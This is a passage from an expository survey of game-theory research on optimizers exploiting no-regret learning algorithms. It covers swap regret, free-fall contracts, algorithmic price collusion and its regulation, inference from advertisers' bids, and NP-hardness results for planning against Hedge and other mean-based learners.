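If profile swap regret is zero, the learner best responds in every part, and the optimizer earns at most V in each, as in the proof for normal-form games. The converse has a geometric proof. The tables with zero profile swap regret form a convex set, so for any table outside it, some optimizer payoffs make that table worth more than every table in the set. The Stackelberg value under those payoffs is the highest value within the set, so the optimizer earns more than its Stackelberg value. For given learner payoffs, low profile swap regret is therefore necessary and sufficient to stop every optimizer from beating its Stackelberg value.

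Profile swap regret is never larger than polytope swap regret, and it can be zero even when polytope swap regret grows linearly. This doesn't contradict Rubinstein and Zhao, because the learner needs more information to use profile swap regret, namely its payoff table and the optimizer's actions. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a rule using only the learner's own payoffs, as Hedge does, still needs low polytope swap regret.

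Calculating the profile swap regret of a finished game is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. A fast method would also compute Stackelberg values in games with private types, which are hard even to approximate. The learner can still keep its profile swap regret to order $\sqrt T$ with a feasible amount of computation in each round.

It does so by steering the table of averages towards the convex set of safe tables, with a technique David Blackwell introduced in 1956. The learner can't describe this set exactly, so it starts with constraints that are easy to handle but may be too strict. If a constraint can't be satisfied, there is a mixture y against which every response violates it. The learner then computes a best response to y. Together, y and this response belong to the safe set but violate the constraint, which shows that the constraint was wrong, and the learner corrects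 it. With ten types and ten actions, the learner's side of the table has 100 entries instead of one for each of ten billion plans. This was the first efficient method to hold the optimizer to the Stackelberg value in such games.

### When the opponent leaves its own rule

An opponent can still exploit a learner with low swap regret by playing a fixed mixed strategy. In the game with Up and Down, this leaves the learner with only 0.55 per round.

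Brown and colleagues studied the same problem from the other player's side. If both players have low swap regret, their average play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over pairs of actions in which neither player can gain by replacing one of its actions with another. In the Up and Down game, the only correlated equilibrium is Up and Left in every round, which gives each player a payoff of 1. The row player could raise its payoff to about 2.45 by playing the fixed mixture instead of following its learning rule.

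Players often have an incentive to abandon a low-swap-regret rule. Each player can get its Stackelberg value by switching to another rule, so two low-swap-regret rules form an approximate equilibrium of the meta-game only if both players already earn their Stackelberg values. Brown and colleagues prove that no pair of such rules meets this condition in almost any game without a pure Nash equilibrium. With generic payoffs, each player has only one Stackelberg outcome, and the two players' outcomes would have to coincide. Each player is the follower in the other's outcome, and followers play pure actions, so both actions would be pure and would form a pure Nash equilibrium.

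Zero-sum games are an exception because the Stackelberg value equals the equilibrium payoff, so neither player gains by switching to another algorithm. In other games, a player needs to know the opponent's payoffs to calculate a Stackelberg strategy. But Brown and colleagues find games in which a player facing a low-swap-regret opponent never loses, and may gain, by switching from low swap regret to the weaker guarantee of low regret.

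### Which rules another rule can improve on

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, ask which rule a learner should choose if it knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's. The optimizer sees the rule and plays the best plan against it. One rule *Pareto-dominates* another if the learner earns at least as much with it against every possible optimizer, and earns more against some by an amount proportional to T. A rule is *Pareto-optimal* if no other rule dominates it.

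They describe each rule by its *menu*, the set of average outcomes that an optimizer can bring about against it in a long game. The optimizer picks the outcome it likes best from this menu. All low-swap-regret rules have the same menu, which consists of best-response outcomes and mixtures of these. Every other low-regret rule's menu contains all of these outcomes. The outcome in which the learner earns 0.55 is on every low-regret rule's menu, so no stricter form of regret could remove it.

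Low-swap-regret rules are Pareto-optimal. For any rule with linear swap regret, there is some optimizer against whom the learner would earn more by using a low-swap-regret rule. Low swap regret can therefore raise the learner's own payoff as well as limit the optimizer's.

FTRL rules, including Hedge, are not always Pareto-optimal. In the worked example, the optimizer has two actions, N and Y, and the learner has these payoffs.

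| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | 0 | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| **Y** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The learner can guarantee itself 0 by playing A, and the optimizer can prevent it from earning more by playing N. Suppose the game lasts 12,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Y in two thirds of the first 6,000 rounds and N in every round after that. In the first half, B and C would each score 1,000 points, so the optimizer plays Y very slightly more often to make the learner choose C. Once the optimizer switches to playing only N, C falls behind B, and the learner plays B until the end, losing 1,000 points. It finishes with 0, but it would have kept the 1,000 points from the first half if it had played A instead of B.

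This outcome is on the menu of every mean-based rule but not of low-swap-regret rules. Removing it can only help the learner. Optimizers who preferred another outcome still choose it, and those who would have chosen this one must choose another, which cannot give the learner a payoff below 0. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that some rule has the reduced menu and dominates every FTRL rule with a bounded, strongly convex penalty in this game. Their proof requires the menu to have finitely many corners, which they verify for this example. They conjecture that the same criterion applies to all low-regret rules.

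The dominating rule need not have low swap regret. Some outcomes with high swap regret benefit both players, so a learner may want to keep them on the menu. The learner can agree to a schedule of moves that leads to such an outcome, with the optimizer signalling its choice in the opening rounds. If the optimizer departs from the schedule, the learner falls back on a low-swap-regret rule. The resulting rule is Pareto-optimal as long as every added outcome has no regret and gives the learner a higher payoff than its guaranteed minimum. Infinitely many rules meet these conditions, and the best one depends on the optimizer's payoffs.

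Even a rule with high regret can be Pareto-optimal. If only one cell of the table gives the learner its highest payoff, always playing that cell's action is one such rule. In the Up and Down game, "always Left" earns the learner more than a low-regret rule does, and it would be Pareto-optimal if the learner's payoff from Up and Left were slightly higher.

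## 2022 to 2026: contracts, prices and who loses when a learner is anticipated

In a zero-sum game, the optimizer can only gain what the learner loses. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses the example of a penalty kick. If the goalkeeper chooses his dives by a low-regret rule, his regret limits what a kicker who knows the rule can gain, because he concedes every extra goal she scores. In other games, the two payoffs need not offset each other, so the optimizer's gain may come from the learner, from a third party such as the customers of two sellers, or from extra output that both players share.

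### A contract that stops paying halfway

In contract theory, a *principal* pays an *agent* whose effort it cannot observe, so the payment has to depend on the result. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agent chooses its effort by a mean-based rule, as a new employee might before learning what the employer rewards. The principal is the optimizer. It uses *linear contracts*, which give the agent a share of what it produces, and it may change the share from round to round.

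In their main example, a success is worth 1 to the principal and a failure is worth nothing.

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

With a share of s, the agent expects s/2 − 1/6 from medium effort and s − 1/2 from high effort. Medium effort becomes worthwhile at a share of 1/3, and high effort becomes better than medium at 2/3. The principal keeps an average of 1/3 per round at either share, because it gets two thirds of a success half the time or one third of a success every time. No other fixed share earns the principal more, so the best fixed contract earns it 4,000 over 12,000 rounds.

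Now suppose the principal pays slightly more than 2/3 for 6,000 rounds and nothing after that.

| | None | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after round 6,000 | 0 | 1,000 | just over 1,000 |
| Change per round after that | 0 | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| Score after round 12,000 | 0 | 0 | about −2,000 |

In the first half, the agent works hard and the principal keeps 2,000 points. Once the pay stops, medium effort almost immediately has the highest cumulative payoff, and it stays ahead of no effort until the end. The agent therefore works without pay for 6,000 rounds, half of which succeed, and the principal keeps all 3,000 points. The principal's total is 5,000, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a *free-fall contract* because the agent's effort falls from level to level after the pay stops.

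The agent finishes with a payoff of 0 and has no regret, since neither medium effort nor idleness would have earned more over the whole game. Its swap regret is 1,000, the cost of the unpaid work.

Whether the agent has lost anything depends on which fixed contract we compare this with. The agent would have earned 2,000 under a fixed share of 2/3 and nothing under a fixed share of 1/3, while the principal would earn the same from either. If high effort costs slightly more than 1/2, the share of 1/3 becomes the principal's only best fixed contract. The principal's additional 1,000 points then come entirely from higher output, and the agent is no worse off.

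### Why the principal pays first

Under a linear contract, an action's score depends only on the number of rounds and the average share paid so far. The average share therefore determines what a mean-based agent does next. Guruganesh and colleagues use this to prove that some free-fall contract is at least as good for the principal as any other sequence of shares. They rewrite an arbitrary sequence in steps that never lower the principal's payoff.

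As long as the agent's effort stays the same, the principal can replace varying shares with their average. The average share changes gradually, so effort moves only one level at a time. Whenever the agent is indifferent between two levels, the principal can pay slightly more to get the higher one. After these changes, effort can fall but never rise during the game.

Suppose the principal still pays something after effort has fallen from high to medium. It could instead spend part of that period paying the share at which the agent is indifferent between the two levels, and pay nothing for the rest. The average at the end would be the same, but the agent would keep working hard during the paid part. The principal can repeat this change until all its payments come at the start.

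The best free-fall contract starts at a share that leaves the agent indifferent between two levels of effort. Its average share over the whole game is another such share, or the same one if a fixed contract is best. The principal can therefore find the best contract by trying every pair of these shares. In the example, the contract starts at 2/3 and averages 1/3, so it pays for the first half of the game.

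The theorem also covers contracts whose payments vary by outcome, if the principal only scales all payments up or down together. If the principal can change them separately, a free-fall contract may not be the best. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find a case with four actions and four outcomes in which no free-fall contract earns more than 0.753 per round, while another plan earns at least 0.764.

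### When the agent gains too

A mean-based agent gets roughly the score of its best action, and this score depends on the average share over the whole game. So the agent gains if the free-fall contract pays a higher average share than the best fixed contract. One example is an agent with three levels of effort besides idleness.

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost | Lowest share at which the agent chooses it | Principal keeps per round at that share |
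|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 0.03 | 10% | 0.27 |
| Medium | 60% | 0.21 | 60% | 0.24 |
| High | 100% | 0.51 | 75% | 0.25 |

The best fixed contract pays 10%. Over 10,000 rounds it earns the principal 2,700 points and the agent nothing. The best free-fall contract pays 75% for 8,000 rounds and nothing for the last 2,000. The principal earns 2,000 points in the paid rounds and 1,200 in the unpaid ones, for a total of 3,200. The agent earns 1,920 while it is paid and loses 420 afterwards, for a net 1,500.

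High effort is too expensive for the principal to buy in every round, but it becomes affordable because the agent keeps working unpaid at the end. An agent with low swap regret would stop working soon after the pay stopped, so the principal would have no reason to start by offering 75%. It would offer 10% throughout, and the agent would earn nothing.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that with n levels of effort, a free-fall contract can multiply the principal's payoff by a factor that grows linearly with n, and the agent's by a factor that grows logarithmically. The effect persists under small changes to the rewards and costs. But they note that the agent is worse off in many other cases. In the auctions of Braverman and colleagues, for instance, a mean-based buyer could lose its entire surplus.

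### When the principal doesn't know how long the game lasts

The principal has to know the number of rounds to time the switch. In the example with 12,000 rounds, the principal has only 2,000 points after round 6,000, the same as under a fixed contract. If the game continues beyond round 12,000, the agent stops working and the principal's total stays at 5,000. A fixed contract would reach that total at round 15,000 and be better from then on. The agent can guarantee itself low regret without knowing when the game will end.

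Guruganesh and colleagues measure uncertainty about the game's length by the ratio between the longest and the shortest possible game. For any advantage over the fixed contract, say 10%, if the ratio is large enough, no plan can guarantee that advantage for every possible length, even if the principal randomizes. To stay ahead by a constant percentage, the principal has to keep lowering the average share it has paid, which cannot fall below zero. Raising the average again uses up what the principal gained by lowering it.

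If the principal could beat the fixed contract when the length is known, it keeps some advantage at every finite ratio, though that advantage may be tiny. An advantage of ε is impossible once the ratio is exponentially large in 1/ε, and in some cases at much smaller ratios.

### Signals, and limits for the general case

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) puts contracts, ordinary games and *persuasion* into a single model. In persuasion, the optimizer is a sender who knows something the learner doesn't and sends a signal about it. The learner has a separate set of scores for each signal.

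Their example of exploitation adapts the game with Left, Mid and Right. Two equally likely states, A and B, replace Top and Bottom, and the learner's payoffs stay the same. In a simplified version, the sender gets 2 if the learner plays Right in state B, loses 2 if the learner plays Right in state A, and gets 0 otherwise. A learner who understands the signals plays Right only when A is at least as likely as B, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

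Against a mean-based learner, the sender can swap the meaning of its signals halfway through. In a game of 4,000 rounds, it sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B for the first 2,000 rounds, then reverses them. Each signal comes up about 1,000 times in each half. If Left gives the learner 0.1 in state A, Left's score for signal 1 is 100 at halftime and falls to zero within the next 100 appearances of that signal. After that, the learner responds to signal 1 with Right, although the signal now always means state B, and the sender earns 2 in each of about 900 rounds. The learner responds to signal 2 with Mid throughout, because Mid takes the entire second half to lose the 1,000 points it gained in the first.

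The sender earns about 1,800, or 0.45 per round, and the learner earns nothing. The learner would also have earned nothing if the sender had never given any useful information, but would have earned 2,200 if the sender had always revealed the state. Both policies give the sender its Stackelberg value, so here too the learner's loss depends on which policy we compare with.

Lin and Chen also work out how quickly the optimizer's payoff approaches the Stackelberg value V when the learner has no private information and no weakly dominated actions. Write Reg for the learner's regret and SReg for its swap regret. Under some mild technical conditions, the optimizer can earn at least

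$$V - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Reg}}{T}}\right)$$

per round with a fixed strategy, and no strategy earns it more than

$$V + O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SReg}}{T}\right).$$

The upper limit is the swap-regret cap, extended to persuasion and contracts. It holds even though a sender knows more than the learner does.

If both kinds of regret are 0.0001 per round, the optimizer's shortfall can be of order 0.01, while its gain is at most of order 0.0001. A learner with average regret δ can play an action that is √δ worse than the best one in a fraction √δ of all rounds. If the optimizer loses a full point in each of those rounds, it loses √δ per round on average. It could make the action it wants more attractive to the learner, but that also lowers its own payoff. In the game with Up and Down, cutting the average regret to a tenth cut the optimizer's shortfall only to a third.

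Lin and Chen prove that the square root is unavoidable in some cases, because whatever strategy the optimizer uses, some learner with low swap regret keeps the optimizer's payoff that far below V. An optimizer who knows only the learner's regret bound therefore risks losing far more than it could gain from such a learner.

### Two sellers and their customers

In the standard model of price competition, two sellers offer the same product, and each customer buys from the cheaper one. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* uses a version in which the sellers have no costs, the highest possible price is 1, and sellers with equal prices share the sale. If prices must be multiples of 0.01, neither seller charges more than 0.02 in a one-round Nash equilibrium, while a monopolist would charge 1.

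Suppose one seller sets its prices by a low-regret rule and the other draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round. With very fine price steps, the learner sells with probability 1 − p at a price of p. Its average earnings of p(1 − p) are highest at a price of 1/2, so it settles there. The random seller makes half of the sales, at an average price of 1/4. It earns 1/8 per round and the learner earns 1/4, so customers pay 0.375 on average. These prices are far above the competitive level, even though the random seller's prices do not react to anything.

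The optimizer can do much better with another fixed mixture. It never charges less than about 0.37, and for every p between 0.37 and 1 its price is above p with probability 0.37/p, so the learner earns an average of 0.37 at any price in this range. The optimizer can make the learner settle just below 1 by charging the highest price slightly more often. The learner then makes 37% of the sales at nearly the full price, and the optimizer makes the rest at an average of 0.58. Each earns about 0.37 per round, so customers pay about 0.74. Numerical calculations in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* give the same result for the optimizer's best fixed mixture with up to 200 price steps.

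In this case both sellers gain and the customers lose, paying about 7,400 over 10,000 rounds instead of at most 200. The learner's low regret guarantees it part of the profit. If the optimizer earns c per round on average, it must charge at least c/2 in a fraction of at least c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have charged c/2 throughout and earned at least c²/8 per round, and low regret means it does almost as well.

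Economists have usually attributed lasting high prices either to threats to punish undercutting or to sellers who fail to maximize profits. Neither explanation applies if the learner has low swap regret. The optimizer's fixed mixture involves no threat, because it does not change in response to undercutting, and it is almost the best the optimizer can do against such a learner. The learner is also responding as well as possible to the mixture, so neither seller can gain much by changing its algorithm.

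### Testing sellers for swap regret

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* was partly a response to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), a proposal for regulators that defines competitive behaviour by low swap regret, which it calls calibrated regret. If every seller meets this standard, average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which in these pricing models means competitive prices. Hartline adds that each seller can meet the standard whatever its rivals do, and that a regulator can test for it without seeing anyone's source code.

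The regulator observes prices and sales, but it has to estimate what a seller would have earned at other prices, and it may not know the seller's costs. It therefore calculates the seller's swap regret for every plausible cost and uses the lowest, which never exceeds the true figure. In Hartline's version of the test, sellers with regret of at most r pass and those with more than 2r fail, with high probability. The test needs four times as much data if either r or the probability with which the seller tries its least-used price is halved.

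In the pricing example, the optimizer would fail the test. The learner nearly always charges just below 1, so the optimizer could have earned almost 1 per round by slightly undercutting it. It earned only 0.37, so its regret is about 0.6 per round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) points out, in reply to the result on collusion without threats, that only a seller who fails the test can lead a learner with low swap regret to high prices.

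The audit does not establish what that seller intended because, as Hartline notes, a seller who deliberately leads the market to high prices looks the same in the data as one who charges too much out of ignorance. The test can also pass sellers it should fail. In a simulation with unknown costs, the algorithms settled on prices that were above the competitive level but would have been competitive for sellers with higher costs.

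Testing for ordinary regret instead would be too lenient. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* gives an example in which both sellers have low regret but prices are still above the competitive level.

### When every player is mean-based

Two sellers who both use mean-based, low-regret rules do reach competitive prices in the model from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. The highest price does worse than some lower price whatever the rival charges, so its score falls further and further behind until both sellers stop using it. Then the next-highest price falls behind in the same way, and so on down to the competitive level. Each stage has to last much longer than the one before, so that the early rounds no longer matter to the scores. With k prices, the proof needs a number of rounds of order

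$$k^{3k}\sqrt{T\log k}.$$

For 20 prices, the first factor alone is about 10^78, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long real sellers would take.

The same argument works in other games. Durmann and Kleber cite a 2026 theorem by Durmann and colleagues, which states that if all players are mean-based, their strategies almost surely converge to *rationalizable* actions. These are the actions left after repeatedly removing every action that does worse than some alternative against all remaining opposing play. The theorem describes what players do in late rounds, whereas low regret only constrains their average play over the whole game.

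In the game with Up and Down, a mean-based row player soon stops playing Down, so the column player moves to Left and earns 1 per round, instead of the 0.55 it got against an optimizer. The theorem doesn't narrow down the outcome in the game with Left, Mid and Right, because every action in that game is rationalizable.

In repeated first-price auctions with fixed values, Deng, Hu and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how many mean-based bidders share the highest value. If there are at least three, their bids converge to a Nash equilibrium. If there are two, the share of rounds in which they play an equilibrium approaches 100%, but their strategies may never converge. If only one bidder has the highest value, play may not approach an equilibrium in either sense.

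The user of a learning agent can also act as an optimizer. Kolumbus and Nisan (2022) studied auctions in which each user tells a low-regret agent what the item is worth and lets the agent bid. In a second-price auction, an agent that keeps losing scores all its losing bids at zero, so it has no incentive to bid as high as its user's value. The winner may then pay much less than the losing user's value. A user who values the item slightly less than a rival does can therefore profit by reporting a higher value to their own agent. Kolumbus and Nisan found that users do best to report truthfully in first-price auctions. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* describes the possible outcomes of such misreporting as collusive, which would mean that the auctioneer loses.

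### What advertisers' bids reveal

The best-known evidence on whether real bidders learn in a way that an optimizer could exploit comes from auctions for ads next to search results. Hartline notes that bids in these auctions often move in cycles and look as if algorithms produced them, so they do not fit an equilibrium of the one-round game. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) assumed low regret instead of equilibrium, an approach that underlies the finding that most bidders on Bing behaved consistently with low regret.

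The analyst knows the bids and the auction rules, but not what a click is worth to the advertiser. For every alternative bid, the analyst can calculate from the data how the advertiser's clicks and payment would have changed. Each alternative therefore rules out some combinations of value per click and regret.

Suppose an advertiser got a click in 50% of the auctions and paid 0.30 per auction on average.

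| Bid | Clicks per auction | Payment per auction | Regret for not having made this bid, at value v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 0.5 | 0.30 | |
| Always high | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.2v − 0.14 |
| Always low | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.24 − 0.3v |

The advertiser's regret is at least the larger of the two expressions. It would be at least 0.06 per auction at a value of 1, because the advertiser should have bid more, and at least 0.09 at a value of 0.5, because the advertiser should have bid less. The lowest possible regret is 0.012, at a value of 0.76. If the analyst assumes a regret of at most 0.03, the value must lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

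Hartline reviews several later tests of the method. Nisan and Noti (2017) assumed that values with lower regret are more likely, and their predictions in experiments with human bidders were better than those of classical models. Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) predicted bids in online advertising auctions. Their method predicted bidders' responses to changes, such as a change in the supply of advertising space, better than classical econometric methods did.

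These results support low regret as a description of bidders, but they do not show which learning rule the bidders use. A bidder with low swap regret also has low regret, and so does one who plays a best response in every round. To test for the mean-based property, an analyst would have to reconstruct the scores before each auction and check whether the advertiser avoids bids whose scores are far behind the best. Those scores depend on the value of a click, which the method has to infer. The method usually selects the value that minimizes the advertiser's regret, which is the estimate most favourable to the low-regret hypothesis.

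Low regret among advertisers does not rule out exploitation either, because the buyer who lost all its gains to a seller's price schedule also ended up with no regret. Evidence of exploitation would have to come from the seller's side of the market. An analyst could look for low prices followed by high ones, but a seller might also raise its prices because demand has grown. To tell the two apart, the analyst would need to know whether the seller based its prices on a prediction of how bidders would learn, and the advertisers' bids do not show this.

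## 2019 to 2026: how hard it is to plan against a known learner

Each profitable plan so far relies on a trick that suits one kind of game, such as free rounds in an auction or a single switch from Top to Bottom. An optimizer facing an unfamiliar game would want a general method for computing the best plan from the payoff table. In 2019 Deng and colleagues turned this task into a geometric problem but did not solve it. Later work showed that no fast method can solve it for all large games unless P = NP.

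### Steering the scores

The learner's N scores, each divided by T, are the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space. The point starts at the origin. The space divides into N regions, one for each action, and a mean-based learner nearly always plays the action whose region contains the point.

A plan is a list of steps. In step i the optimizer plays a mixture $\alpha_i$ for a share $t_i$ of the game, which moves the point in a straight line. If a step crosses a border, we split it there, so that each step stays in one region. With $b_i$ for the learner's action in that region, the optimizer earns

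$$U = \sum_i t_i\,u_O(\alpha_i, b_i)$$

per round. Let U* be the highest value that plans can reach or approach. Deng and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0, some plan earns at least (U* − ε)T − o(T) against any mean-based learner, and that no plan written in advance can guarantee (U* + ε)T.

The first half holds because random draws from the optimizer's mixtures move the true scores only about $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ points off the planned path. Away from the borders, the leading action is ahead by a fixed share of T, which exceeds γT in a long game. The proof of the second half uses a mean-based learner that picks, among all actions within γT of the lead, the one worst for the optimizer.

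Adding the same number to every score does not change which action leads, so only the differences between scores matter. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, we only need to track the leads of Left and Mid over Right. With e = 0.1, a round of Top changes these leads by 0.1 and −1, and a round of Bottom changes them by −1 and 1. The single switch looks like this, with leads given as shares of T.

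| Step | Share of the game | Left's lead afterwards | Mid's lead afterwards | Learner plays | Optimizer earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.50 | Left | 0 |
| Bottom | 0.05 | 0 | −0.45 | Left | 0 |
| Bottom | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | Right | 2 |

The optimizer can merge the first two steps into one, playing Top 91% of the time for 55% of the game. The learner plays Left in both steps, so the optimizer's payoff depends only on how often it plays each action, and the point ends up in the same place. This works for any consecutive steps in one region, because the regions are convex and the straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. (In this example the merged step runs exactly along the border between Left and Right. The control problem settles such ties in the optimizer's favour, since the optimizer can bend the path slightly, here by playing Top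 first.)

The problem is also scale-invariant. Each region is a cone with its tip at the origin, so if every step takes twice as long, the learner goes through the same actions and the optimizer earns twice as much. A path that leads from some point P back to P is useful because the optimizer can repeat it until the game ends. If the path instead leads to λP, a point further out in the same direction, the optimizer can repeat it with every step λ times as long.

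### A conjecture about short plans

The number-matching game of Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos has such a loop. The optimizer earns 1 for a match, while the learner earns 1 for being one number ahead and 1/2 for being two ahead. Suppose 1 and 3 have equal scores and 2 is 1,000 points behind. The optimizer then plays 1 and 3 equally often for 4,000 rounds.

| | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
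| Before | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |
| After 4,000 rounds | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The learner plays 1 throughout, so the optimizer earns 1 in half of the rounds. Afterwards 1 and 2 are level and 3 is 1,000 points behind, which is the starting position with every number moved up by one. The optimizer therefore continues with 2 and 1, then with 3 and 2, and is back at the beginning after three steps. It earns 1/2 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3. (The steps have to be long compared with γT, so that the learner has nearly always settled on the leading number.)

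No plan can do better against a low-regret learner in this game. The three scores together rise by 1.5 points per round, so the best one rises by at least 1/2 per round on average. The learner therefore averages at least 1/2 minus its regret per round. Since the two players never earn more than 1 between them in a round, the opponent averages at most 1/2 plus the learner's regret per round.

Deng and colleagues conjectured that the optimizer can always reach U* with a short plan like these, either at most N steps from the origin, each in a different region, or a loop of at most N steps in different regions that leads from P to λP for some λ ≥ 1. The single switch needs two steps and the number-matching loop needs three, both with N = 3. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample.

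Deng and colleagues also left open whether any procedure can compute U* in finite time, however slowly. A proof of the conjecture would answer that. Once the order of the regions is fixed, finding the best plan from the origin is a linear program, because both the path and the payoff are linear in the time spent on each action. (For loops, one also has to search over λ.) There are only 15 possible orders with three learner actions, but nearly ten million with ten and more than 10^18 with 20. Even if the conjecture is true, finding the right order could take far too long in a large game.

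### Round trips as games

The first hardness proofs use games in which the only difficulty is choosing a good order of actions. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) showed in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* that planning against a learner that uses fictitious play is at least as hard as the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network of one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. No known algorithm solves this problem quickly for every network, and finding one would prove that P equals NP.

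In their game, the optimizer's actions are the roads. The learner has two actions for each town, a location and an alarm. The optimizer earns 1 if it plays a road that leaves the town whose location the learner is playing, and 0 otherwise. When the optimizer plays a road, the location it leads to gains 1 point, the location it leaves loses 4, and the alarm of the town it leaves gains 0.85. The learner therefore follows the optimizer from town to town. If the optimizer returns to a town it has already left, that location ends up at −2 points, so an alarm has more points and the optimizer earns nothing. The starting town's location loses only 0.1 points when the optimizer leaves, so a final return brings it to 0.9, just above the alarms.

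With n towns, the optimizer can earn n + 1 points in n + 1 rounds exactly when the round trip exists. Assos and colleagues point out limits to this result. It concerns a difference of a single point, so a fast method might still come within o(T) of the best plan. Fictitious play is also not a no-regret rule, and the optimizer is restricted to pure actions.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, removed the first two limits. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a plan within cT of the best one against Hedge, for some constant c > 0. This holds even if the learning rate is as low as $T^{-0.99}$ and the number of actions is at most a small power of T.

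Hedge changes its behaviour too slowly to follow the optimizer to a new town in every round, so each leg of the trip now takes about k rounds. The problem behind the proof is a version of the travelling salesman problem in which each link between two cities has a weight of 1 or 2 and the goal is a round trip with the largest total weight. The optimizer earns roughly k times the weight of its trip. Each city has one alarm for arrivals and one for departures. They start k points below zero and gain 2 points per round of arrivals or departures, so they take over if the optimizer uses a city for much longer than k rounds. (This version gives some of the learner's actions a head start or a handicap, which Assos and colleagues then remove with a further construction.)

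Even finding a trip with more than 1,067/1,068 of the largest possible weight is NP-hard. That gap is small, so the loss in the theorem is small too. In the version with head starts, the proof rules out a fast method that always earns at least 1,069/1,070 (about 99.9%) of the best plan's total, but it does not rule out one that always earns 99%.

### Activate, harvest and avoid the alarms

In 2026 Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result from Hedge to every full-feedback mean-based learner whose probabilities follow from the payoff history by a fixed rule, provided that γT grows slowly enough. Hedge with its usual learning rate meets this condition, because its γT grows only slightly faster than the square root of T. The theorem does not require the learner to have low regret. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time optimizer can always come within cT of the payoff from the best sequence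 of pure actions, even if it knows the learner's rule exactly and can mix its own actions in every round.

Their first proof was about 50 pages long, again relied on the travelling salesman problem, and required an extra assumption about the learner. The final version uses the Independent Set problem, where the task is to find a large set of vertices in a graph, no two of which are joined by an edge.

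The optimizer has one setup action and two actions for each vertex, activate and harvest. The learner has a neutral action, a reward action and an alarm for each vertex, and an alarm for each edge. The optimizer earns 1 if it harvests a vertex while the learner plays that vertex's reward action, and 0 otherwise. In a graph with N vertices, the learner's payoffs are as follows.

| Optimizer plays | Neutral | Reward action of v | Alarm of v | Alarm of an edge at v |
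|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Setup** | 0 | −1/N | −3/(2N) | −3/(2N) |
| **Activate v** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Harvest v** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In a graph of three vertices in a row, with A joined to B and B joined to C, the largest independent set is A and C. In a game of 9,000 rounds, the optimizer can proceed like this.

| After | Round | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C | Alarm AB | Alarm BC | Optimizer's total |
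|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 3,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,500 | −1,500 | 0 |
| Activating A | 4,500 | 500 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,500 | 0 |
| Harvesting A | 5,000 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,500 | 500 |
| Activating C | 6,500 | 0 | −1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Harvesting C | 7,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the optimizer activated B after A, the reward action of B would also reach 500, but the alarm for the edge AB would reach 1,500. The learner would then play the alarm, and the optimizer would gain nothing from harvesting B. Each vertex also has its own alarm, which stops the optimizer from using that vertex again. If the optimizer activated A for another 500 rounds, A's reward action and alarm would both be at 500, and the alarm would take the lead as soon as harvesting began. Only more setup lowers the alarms, by 1.5 points for every N rounds.

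A large independent set therefore gives the optimizer a profitable plan. The proof also needs the converse, that every profitable plan yields a large independent set, even if the optimizer mixes all its actions in every round. The setup level is the number of setup rounds divided by N. Apart from small errors, a vertex is profitable only while its activation count is at least the setup level and its neighbours' counts are at most half that level.

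Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis therefore collect all vertices whose count is at least 90% of the setup level and whose neighbours' counts are at most 60% of it. Two neighbours cannot both qualify, even at different moments, while the setup level grows from L to less than 1.5L. The first to qualify has a count of at least 0.9L, and that count never falls. Its neighbour could qualify only if that count were below 0.6 × 1.5L = 0.9L. Mixing doesn't help the optimizer, because the argument also holds when the counts are fractions.

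An independent set of size s lets the optimizer earn about sT/(6N), and a plan that earns R yields an independent set of at least about RN/(6T) vertices. Converting a set into a plan and back can therefore shrink it by a factor of 36. The proof still works because Dinur and Safra had shown that, for some constant r, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with an independent set of N/r vertices from graphs whose largest independent set is 128 times smaller. A fast planner that always earned more than 36/128, or about 28%, of the best total could be used to distinguish them. Their result also holds for any factor larger than 128, with a larger r, so no fast planner can guarantee any fixed percentage of the best total in all such games.

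This is much stronger than ruling out 99.9%, but the amounts at stake are small. The constant c in the theorem is 1/(24r), and r may be large. If r were 256, the loss would be about 0.00016 points per round.

### What an optimizer can still plan

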